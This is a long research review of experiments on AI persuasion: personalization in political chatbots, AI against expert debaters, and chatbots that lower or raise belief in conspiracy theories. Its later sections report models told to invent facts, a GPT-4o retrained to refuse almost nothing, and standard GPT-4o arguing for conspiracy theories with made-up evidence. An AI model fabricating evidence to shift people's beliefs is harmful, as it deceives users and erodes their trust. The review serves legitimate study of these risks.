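Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran the largest experiments of this kind. In three studies, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political positions. The 707 positions included lifting the two-child cap on benefits. Each person first rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The model then argued for the position, whatever the person thought of it, in a conversation that lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards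 the person rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues had all participants explain their view, and randomly assigned whether the model would be told about it. They personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add information about the person to the model's instructions. In the first study, this information was the person's starting score and written explanation. The later studies added age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the view and how much the issue mattered to the person.

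The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) some models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations from the first study, roughly half of which came with a profile of the user. They then trained a separate reward model to predict how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn it scored at least 12 possible replies, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The reward model had access to the user's profile in about half of the conversations.

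Most experiments with written messages matched texts to readers' traits. These profiles also contained people's own reasons, so a model could tailor its messages to those reasons from the first one.

Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so personalization made them about 5% more persuasive. The average combines eleven comparisons, which ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points. Four of them were reliably above zero.

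None of the three methods stood out consistently. Among open-weight models in the second study, a profile added more with a reward model (0.89 points, or 0.94 with fine-tuning as well) than without one (0.25 points with no special training, 0.02 after fine-tuning). In the third study, which used models from OpenAI and xAI, a profile added less with a reward model (0.35 points) than without one (0.77 points).

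The researchers also varied the model's persuasion strategy at random. The table compares each strategy with a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Instruction to the model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Mix any of the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Argue like a debater | +1.26 |
| Say that similar people agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 |
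| Appeal to the user's moral values (moral reframing) | −0.78 |
| Draw out the user's views before arguing (deep canvassing) | −1.53 |

Telling a model to supply facts increased persuasion about five times as much as giving it a profile of the user. The two least effective strategies both involve tailoring. For moral reframing, the model had to explore the user's values and present the position as a way of upholding them. For deep canvassing, it had to listen at length before making its case. Both take up turns that the model could have spent on evidence, and moral reframing also appeals to people's values rather than their beliefs. The results are evidence against these two techniques as current models carry them out, but weaker evidence about whether answering a person's stated reason with relevant facts helps.

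### Why GPT-4 seemed to gain more in debates

A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. Salvi and colleagues published it in 2025. Their earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), covers 820 people who debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponents, their odds of moving towards its position were 81.7% higher than for people who debated a human. For example, if 30% of people moved towards a human opponent's position, about 44% would move towards GPT-4's. GPT-4 also did better than humans when it had no personal information, but that difference could easily have been chance.

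Both of these results compare GPT-4 with people, so neither measures the effect of personalization. GPT-4 reliably beat people only when it had their personal information, but this doesn't show that the information made the difference, because two effects can be almost the same size even if only one is reliable.

The debate study was also too small to detect an effect of 0.43 points. In the 2025 experiments, a comparison among about 2,000 people had a margin of error of around 1.4 points, more than three times the average effect. The debate study had 820 people, so its margin would be wider.

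The format may have mattered too. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, so GPT-4 had little input from its opponents before it had presented much of its case. Advance information could be more useful in that format than in seven turns of free conversation. Better information is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4 had only demographics, while Hackenburg's models often had people's own reasons and still gained little.

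Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang point out in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) that personalization worked in the debates for opinions of low or medium strength but not for strongly held ones. If it had worked by avoiding clashes with firm beliefs, it should have been especially useful for strongly held opinions.

They also describe a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues that shows why a comparison group matters. In the first three, chatbots personalized their answers to people's political preferences, and researchers who later analyzed the conversations identified personalization as the most effective strategy. In the fourth, some people talked with a chatbot that did not personalize, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them and the people whose chatbot did. The earlier finding may have arisen because chatbots personalize more when a conversation is already going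 well.

### Context, bodily signals and memory

Yazan and colleagues varied how a chatbot explained its arguments but kept the arguments the same. They asked 407 people to imagine a city called Harborview that was planning a flood barrier. Participants read a recommendation from experts to set money aside for the project's risks, then decided whether to approve it. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.4, used prepared points to argue against the experts. For some participants, it said it would explain things in terms of their background and drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. For some, it also used a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis.

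The neutral assistant, which ignored people's backgrounds, was the most persuasive, measured by how much their confidence in the experts changed. Adding either personal context or warmth made the assistant less persuasive, while adding both made it about as persuasive as the neutral one. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they used.

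Participants had no prior beliefs about Harborview, so the assistant had none to avoid contradicting. It also didn't know what they had decided. The experiment therefore tests whether a familiar context persuades people by itself, and the results give no sign that it does. Announcing the tailoring may also have put some people off.

A much smaller experiment found a much larger effect from information that people had not knowingly provided. Wei and colleagues had 24 people each hold four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they had chosen themselves. The chatbot always took the opposite side, and in some conversations it received the user's heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset. In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received these signals and 2.33 when it did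 not.

Across all four conversations, the signals were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 1 to 7. On a 0–100 scale that would be about 9.5 points, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18. People moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

The signals may not have caused the difference, because when the chatbot received them, it also had instructions to infer the user's state of mind and adapt its tone. With both, its replies contained a question mark 68% of the time, compared with 92% without sensing. In a preliminary test, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation unless the model had both the signals and the instructions, so the signals did change what it wrote. But someone else's heart rate might have changed it just as much. An experiment that swapped users' signals would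 show whether accurate information about the person mattered.

Personal information might also build trust over a longer period. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment, people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed mainly because they kept using it, rather than because it had information about them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which users found a chatbot with access to past conversations no more enjoyable, but saw it as more like a friend than a tool. People may be less vigilant towards a source they regard as a friend. Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether their chatbot could change people's beliefs.

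### What a chatbot learns without a profile

Suppose the town council gives the shopkeeper a chatbot instead of a letter. One version has her written objection and opens with figures on shops' takings. Another has no information about her and opens with cleaner air. When she answers that her customers come by car, the second version now has her objection too, and its next reply is about takings.

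The models without profiles in the 2025 experiments were in a similar position to the second version. For most strategies, their instructions were to respond to the user's own statements and questions. Users had also just written down their reasons, so they probably had them in mind when the conversation began. Because both groups of models could tailor their replies once the user had spoken, the experiments measured the value of knowing those reasons in advance, not the value of all tailoring.

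A rough calculation shows how small that advantage could be even if answering people's reasons were essential. The calculation assumes that each of seven replies persuades equally if it addresses the person's reason and has no effect if it doesn't. Without a profile, the model's first reply misses the reason, and the other six produce its 8.5 points. A profile would make the first reply useful too, adding only about 1.4 points, even though tailoring accounts for the conversation's whole effect in this example.

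The actual gain of 0.43 was even smaller, perhaps because a generic opening is often relevant by luck. Some people never say why they disagree, and a profile should make a lasting difference with them. It could also help because people seldom volunteer how confident they are or how much they trust AI. These possibilities make the small gain more informative, but they don't remove the limit.

Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to a given message. If those theories are right, choosing messages for each person would add little. But if models without profiles were already adapting to each user, the gain from a profile could be small even if people differed a great deal.

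Conversation persuaded people more than a fixed text did, which is partial evidence that adapting helps. Some participants in the first study read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it, and some in the third read one by GPT-4.5. Conversation moved people 2.94 points more than the message in the first study and 3.60 points more in the third. The paper gives these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 points is about 48% of the 6.1 it reports for GPT-4o's message.

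In the first study, about half of the written messages were personalized, so the conversations did not outperform them merely because the messages lacked personal information. But the model can present more evidence in a conversation than in a short text, and it can return to the same point. The user also spends about nine minutes on the subject, has to compose replies, and may feel some obligation to a partner who keeps answering. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences from the benefit of answering the user's reasons.

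A better comparison would use replies of equal length with the same number of claims. One chatbot would answer what the user said, while another would send replies written for a different user who held the same position for different reasons. If the first persuaded more people, the difference would come from fitting the replies to the user.

### How many claims a chatbot makes

Conversations may persuade mainly because they contain a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Strategies that led models to make more claims also tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. When instructed to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Information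 density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across experimental conditions. Facts also appear to account for much of the persuasion in conversations about conspiracy theories.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by slowing the AI down. They first had AI models and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, try to change people's views on British policies. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

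The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters made more claims afterwards, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. When the researchers also limited the AI to replies of about 55 words with a delay of about 92 seconds, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

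The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. People rated the slower AI nearly 12 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, and 6.8 points lower on how much they felt it understood them.

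This is strong evidence that speed and length give AI its advantage over experts, but weaker evidence that the number of facts is the whole reason. A 294-word reply has room for more evidence and for a fuller answer to what the user has said, and the restriction reduced both. Much of the persuasion evidently doesn't require a large number of claims, since the slower AI still moved people by nearly 10 points with about 12 claims, and the faster one gained only about 4 more points with 25 additional claims.

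Making more claims may also partly replace tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument the person is receptive to. As an example of the last possibility, if each claim had an independent 10% chance of answering a person's main objection, 12 claims would have a 72% chance of including an answer, and 37 claims would have a 98% chance. A persuader who could make 37 claims would then have little need to know the objection in advance, although it would still matter that one of the claims answered it.

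Many people in the experiments also came to support positions they had initially opposed. Among those who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders. This is compatible with coherence checking, because a position can clash with someone's beliefs while much of the evidence for it does not. The shopkeeper likewise rejected the claim about closing streets but accepted the reports from other towns. But the researchers did not ask people how plausible they found each claim, so the results don't show that coherence checking explains why they changed their minds.

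People were poor at noticing which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Most people probably have no firm belief about a particular cost or percentage in British policy, so a wrong but believable figure doesn't contradict anything they already believe.

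False claims don't seem to be especially persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent facts whenever this would help it persuade. It made more inaccurate claims than when it was told to supply information, but it was no more persuasive. Models often became less accurate when they made more factual claims. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasized information.

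Most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's effect after a month was 36% to 42% of its original size. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

### Arguing back less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may also leave people less opportunity to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, because opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade faster. It didn't, which is some evidence against this explanation.

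People may also object less because they see no point in arguing with a machine. The marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes experiments on this with his co-author Jung in *From People to Prompts* (2026). Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against everyone's initial view. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

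In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought AI had no real opinions, or that its programming fixed its position. Tomaino concludes that people put less effort into defending their view when they don't expect to change their partner's mind.

Similarly, participants in the GPT-4 debates were more inclined to agree with their opponent if they believed it was an AI, according to FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI*. The belief may have made them agree, or they may have changed their minds first and then decided that their opponent must have been an AI. Tomaino and Jung avoided this ambiguity by randomly assigning what participants were told about whom they were talking to. However, few people have much at stake in choosing when to exercise, and they may argue harder with an AI about something they care about.

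If people notice that a chatbot's claim clashes with their beliefs but don't object, they lose a chance to hear the chatbot defend or withdraw it. They also reveal less about what they believe, which would give a chatbot without a profile less to adapt to. A profile should therefore matter most for users who argue back least, but the experiments with profiles have not reported whether it does.

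## Conversations that argue against a person's conspiracy belief

Conspiracy theories explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. Some plots are real, but many popular theories contradict the evidence, and believers seldom give them up. Experiments since 2024 have found that a chatbot that tells believers outright that their theory is false can lower their belief considerably in less than ten minutes. This should not happen if people reject claims that clash with what they already believe.

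When Costello, Pennycook and Rand began the research reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), there was little evidence that any correction worked on people who already believed a conspiracy theory. A popular explanation was that these beliefs satisfy psychological needs, such as a desire for certainty or control, so evidence hardly matters. The researchers suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. Two people who believe the same theory may have very different evidence for it, and a standard rebuttal may not address either person's evidence. A language model can respond to the evidence each person gives.

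### How the conversations work

The procedure has five steps.

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they believe and writes down the evidence or experiences that support it.
2. A language model restates the theory in one sentence.
3. The participant rates that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rate it at 50 or above count as believers.
4. A chatbot, in this case GPT-4 Turbo, receives the rating and the written reasons, along with instructions to persuade the participant that the theory is unsupported. They talk for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
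5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

The conversation opens with the participant's written reasons for the belief, so the chatbot can answer them in its first reply. In the political experiments, a chatbot without a profile of its user had to wait for the user to object. People in a control group talk with the chatbot about an unrelated subject.

### The first results and their correction

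In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points (1.15 standard deviations) more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (0.79 standard deviations). People who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their original belief on average. In the first experiment, 27.4% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

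The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and detected no return towards the original belief. That is unusual for a short conversation. In the British political experiments, more than half of GPT-4o's effect had disappeared after a month.

The effect was smaller among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4.

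These figures come from the original article, which contained errors. *Science*, which published it, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, the researchers posted corrected files in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%.

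Other evidence suggests that the errors affect the exact numbers more than the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also reduced belief in antisemitic theories.

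### Changing one part of the conversation at a time

Unlike ordinary corrections, the 2024 conversations were long, polite, full of facts and specific to each person, and they came from a machine that the researchers described as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model.

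Most versions in the first experiment changed the chatbot's instructions or what people knew about its purpose. In one version, the chatbot had to give accurate information about the evidence, with no instruction to persuade. In another, it had to persuade in as few words as possible, which cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot would try to change their mind, and others that they would be debating it.

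Two versions of the study tested whether the way belief was measured had affected the results. The sentence that people rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they had stopped believing one detail. For some participants, the model therefore left that evidence out of the sentence. Others rated their belief before explaining it in detail, in case writing the explanation had affected the first rating.

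In the last version, the chatbot still had to persuade people and say that it thought the theory was false, but it could not use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other reasoning.

| Version | People | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| Inform, don't persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Short replies | 137 | 13.8 |
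| Presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Persuasive aim disclosed | 132 | 9.1 |
| Own evidence left out of the rated sentence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before the detailed explanation | 137 | 10.3 |
| No facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 203 | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning did reliably worse than the standard conversation. Ratings fell by 3.8 points after that version, and even this may overstate its effect, because the first experiment had no control group and ratings in the second experiment's control group fell by 1.4 points.

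The version of the chatbot without evidence used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about people the events had affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The second experiment tested whether people needed a conversation to be persuaded. Some participants received a single message that answered the reasons they had written down, and they could not reply. Compared with the control group, this message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The conversation's two further rounds may add something, but most of the persuasion doesn't depend on answering back, building rapport or gradually wearing down objections.

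Many participants still believed their theory at the end. In the second experiment, the average belief rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the standard conversation. Among people who had started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

### Differences the study could have missed

Failing to detect a difference between two versions doesn't show that they worked equally well. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points from the standard conversation, which is more than half of that conversation's effect. The comparison between the conversation and the single message was more precise and could have detected a difference of about 4.6 points.

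The short conversations were likely somewhere between 1.5 points less effective and 6.9 points more effective than the standard ones, so brevity probably did little harm. Disclosing the chatbot's aim likely made the conversations somewhere between 6.1 points less effective and 2.5 points more effective, so such a warning could remove more than half of the effect.

The disclosure was also rather weak. Participants read in the same instructions that the chatbot would try to persuade them and that it was "neutral and non-judgmental". A blunter warning might have made them more careful.

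The short conversations contained 17.7 factual claims on average, compared with 26.2 in the standard ones. In the British political experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points, which is more than the results for conspiracy beliefs make plausible. Having the right evidence may therefore matter more for these beliefs than the number of claims.

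*Just the Facts* also examined which conversations reduced belief most. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's first message in each one for different kinds of persuasion. Where the message scored one standard deviation higher on facts and rebuttal, belief fell by 4.9 points more. Citing experts and credible sources was also associated with larger drops, but building rapport made almost no difference. These are associations, and some theories may be easier to refute with facts than others.

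### Who people think is arguing with them

People might also have changed their minds because they regard an AI as an impartial authority. The chatbot's success would then depend more on source vigilance, people's check on whether a source can be trusted, than on its arguments.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested conversations with a language model in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people. Some participants thought the model was a human expert, and their conspiracy beliefs fell about as much as other participants' did. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the conversations also reduced belief in other questionable ideas.

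The arguments can evidently persuade people who don't think their partner is a machine. But experts are credible sources too, so this experiment can't show what happens when the same arguments come from somebody people distrust. It also doesn't show that human experts would do as well, because few could recall detailed evidence about whichever theory a stranger named.

The chatbot persuaded people who distrusted AI, though less effectively than people who trusted it. *Just the Facts* pooled its second experiment with the two from 2024, a total of 2,594 people. The conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated one did among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, and by 17.4 points more among people one standard deviation above it.

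### A false conclusion and believable reasons

Participants rated their belief in their theories at about 80 out of 100, and the chatbot argued directly that the theories were wrong. Even the chatbot that could not use facts had to make its disagreement clear. The chatbot's success is therefore not evidence that tailored messages get past coherence checking unnoticed.

The chatbot may still have used people's beliefs by supporting an unwelcome conclusion with claims they found plausible, as the council did with the shopkeeper.

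A conversation about the Moon landings shows how this could work. The chatbot pointed out that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. Suppose Omar is 80% sure that NASA filmed the landings in a studio, and his only evidence is that the flag seems to wave in the photographs. He thinks a flag would look like that with probability 0.9 in a studio and 0.1 on the Moon, so the photographs multiplied his odds that the landings were filmed in a studio by nine.

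A rod doesn't conflict with anything Omar knows about flags, so he can accept that there was one while still thinking the landings were fake. But a flag on a rod would look much the same on the Moon or on Earth, so the photographs no longer count as evidence. Removing them divides his odds of four to one by nine, leaving four to nine, or a probability of about 31%.

Lena is also 80% sure that the landings were fake, but her reason is that the photographs show no stars. She can accept the claim about the rod just as easily, and it leaves her at 80%. The chatbot would have to explain to her that a camera set for a brightly lit surface is unlikely to capture faint stars.

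Real participants changed their beliefs much less than Omar did. They may have had several reasons for their belief, accepted only part of the rebuttal, or kept believing for reasons they never wrote down. The example only shows how answering a person's own reason could weaken a belief that other true facts don't affect.

The example also shows why tailoring might not be necessary. A general article about the Moon landings could explain both the rod and the stars, and so answer Omar and Lena equally well. If most believers in a theory rely on the same few pieces of evidence, a persuader who answers all of them has little need to know which one matters to a particular reader. "Good evidence" would then be a sufficient explanation, provided it means evidence that looks good to the reader. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is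 truth constrained* that the same method can also promote conspiracy theories.

### The missing comparison

To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary the evidence and the chatbot's knowledge of the person independently. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* varied only the evidence. Every chatbot that argued about a conspiracy theory, including the one that could not use facts, received the person's written reasons.

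| | Uses evidence and reasoning | Uses neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the person's reasons** | 10.9 points | 3.8 points |
| **Doesn't know them** | Not tested | Not tested |

The top row shows that knowing someone's reasons achieves little if the chatbot can't argue against them, but not whether it helps a chatbot that can. The instructions for the version without facts ruled out counterevidence and alternative explanations, which a chatbot would use to answer a person's reasons, so that version removed both good evidence and meaningful tailoring.

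Participants whose belief had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what had persuaded them. Most cited facts, logic or answers to their own claims, while far fewer mentioned the chatbot's expertise. Those it hadn't persuaded often complained that its replies lacked depth or evidence, or that it was biased. But a participant who had seen only a tailored argument couldn't know whether a general one would have worked as well.

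Participants who had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as those who had heard few. The chatbot may have answered points that earlier critics had missed, or it may have explained familiar points better. The researchers did not ask participants which of its arguments were new to them. Participants who thought the arguments they had heard before were weak changed their beliefs less.

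Other research shows the value of making corrections specific to the theory. Stasielowicz analysed data from 28,000 people and found larger effects when a correction addressed the particular beliefs that the researchers measured, according to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Examining the dates, timelines and numbers in a theory also worked better than encouraging general scepticism. A good article about vaccines could do both without any knowledge of the reader, whereas a reply to Ana's complaint about overcharging addresses her own reason for her belief.

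Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge the gap and suggest that future experiments vary personalization separately from the selection, amount, sourcing and framing of the evidence.

### Theories that were only days old

The closest comparison comes from Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They tested whether a chatbot could still persuade people when investigators had published few facts and nobody had assembled a thorough rebuttal. They ran one experiment in July 2024, days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, and another in September 2025, about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

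The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 about the second. Both experiments assigned half the participants to a conversation about their theory and a quarter to an unrelated conversation. The remaining quarter all read the same list of facts about the event. The table shows how much more people's belief in their own theories fell after the conversation about their theory than in each comparison group.

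| Event | Compared with an unrelated conversation | Compared with the fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Trump | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Killing of Kirk | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Going by the two columns, the fact sheet lowered belief by only about 1 point more than an unrelated conversation did. The advantage of discussing a person's theory over giving them the fact sheet is more certain in the Kirk experiment, because in the Trump experiment 32 people dropped out during the conversation about their theory and nobody dropped out while reading the facts. The researchers counted the dropouts as people whose beliefs hadn't changed, but under harsher assumptions about them the advantage could disappear.

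The chatbots, two versions of Google's Gemini, argued differently about the two events. Almost nothing was known about the motives of Trump's attacker, and the chatbot relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often urged people to be cautious or asked what evidence would support their suspicions. It still lowered belief by 7 points, about half the effect on older theories in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, although the two studies used different models and different people.

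A chatbot can therefore persuade with fewer facts if it can still reason about them. This chatbot, unlike the story-telling one in *Just the Facts*, could argue that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot, which even a suspicious person may accept. New beliefs may also be easier to change, because believers have had less time to collect support for them.

The evidence for lasting effects is weaker than in 2024. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had discussed their theory were less inclined to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting. Both follow-ups measured beliefs about new events, so they don't show how well people's original change of mind lasted.

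### How good a substitute the fact sheet is

The fact sheet gave everyone the same information, but it doesn't supply the missing untailored evidence because it contained hardly any argument. It opened by advising readers to separate speculation from facts, then described the event, the suspect and the investigation.

For the attack on Trump, it covered the gunman's age, party registration and lack of a criminal record, as well as the political reaction. It left out that investigators had found no sign of staging. The chatbot's instructions included this, along with the facts that investigators had rejected false identifications of the gunman and that the photographs were genuine. The chatbot therefore had better evidence as well as information about the person.

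Some items on the sheet might even have encouraged suspicion. It listed a remote transmitter on the gunman's body, a possible link to devices in his car and home, and questions about security failures. Anyone who already thought officials had allowed the attack could have taken those questions as support.

The Kirk experiment made a fairer comparison, because the sheet and the chatbot's instructions contained nearly the same description of the event. But the chatbot could also search the web to check facts, and it was instructed to make the strongest case it could, which the sheet was not written to do. Some people believed that Israel was responsible or that the police were covering something up, and the sheet addressed neither theory. A reader who suspected Israel could accept everything on it without seeing a conflict.

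Readers check a message only against the beliefs it brings to mind, so a list of facts that never mentions a conspiracy theory may not prompt anyone to reconsider that theory. The fact sheet's poor result is good evidence that facts need to come with an argument about the belief, but much weaker evidence that the argument has to be tailored to the individual.

The sheet and the conversation also differed in format, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the single tailored message in *Just the Facts* was also one-way and still lowered belief by about 10 points more than an unrelated conversation. The two main remaining differences are that this message, unlike the sheet, argued against the reader's theory and answered the reader's own reasons. The theories it addressed were also older and better documented, which would have made any argument against them stronger.

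### Adding the missing groups

The comparison suggested for the shopkeepers' letters would help here too. One new group would read the best general rebuttal the same model could write, matched to the tailored message in length and number of claims. Another would read a message written for a believer with different reasons, so someone like Lena, for example, would get the reply about the flag.

If good evidence is enough, the general rebuttal should work about as well as the tailored one. If answering the reader's own reasons matters, Lena's belief should change less after she reads about the flag than after she reads about the stars. Both predictions could hold, since a general rebuttal might cover the flag and the stars.

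None of these experiments measured how believable readers found each claim. Measuring this would show whether readers accept the claims but still reject the conclusion.

The groups would have to be large to detect a small benefit. With about 350 people in each group, *Just the Facts* could reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points between the conversation and the single message. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, detecting half that difference would take about 1,400 people per group. Detecting a benefit as small as the 0.43 points that profiles added in the British political experiments would take about 40,000 per group.

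## Conversations that argue for a false belief

If a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, it may also be able to talk them into one. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They kept most of the debunking procedure, but half the participants talked with a chatbot that argued for the theory instead of against it.

Participants each named a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 on the same 0–100 scale the debunking studies used. This made the comparison fair, because convinced believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways. It also meant that participants had little settled disbelief for the chatbot's claims to contradict.

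In most of the experiments, the chatbot was told to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert, and invent evidence if necessary. Participants sent four or five messages on average.

### Similar effects in both directions

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to refuse almost no requests. From a starting point of about 55, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory or fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance. Nobody in these experiments discussed an unrelated subject, but people who did in the debunking studies barely changed their beliefs. An automated fact-check rated 91% of participants' theories as false and only 2% as true, so most people whose belief rose had moved away from the truth.

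When the chatbot argued against a theory, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. The averages don't show this difference. The promoting chatbot more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking one led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

Removing the safeguards proved unnecessary. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. It raised belief by 11.9 points when instructed to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when instructed to argue against it. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence, and the participant's rating rose to 99%. Few participants' ratings changed nearly that much.

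People didn't seem to hold the deception against the chatbot. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 and the debunking chatbot's at 3.84. They also said the promoting chatbot gave them more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14) and was more collaborative, and they rated the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot was also challenging their judgement. The second experiment produced similar ratings. However, in a combined analysis of all four experiments, people rated the debunking chatbot higher overall, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the changes in belief.

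### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the three versions. A claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker with web access scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief, arguing for | Belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
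|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

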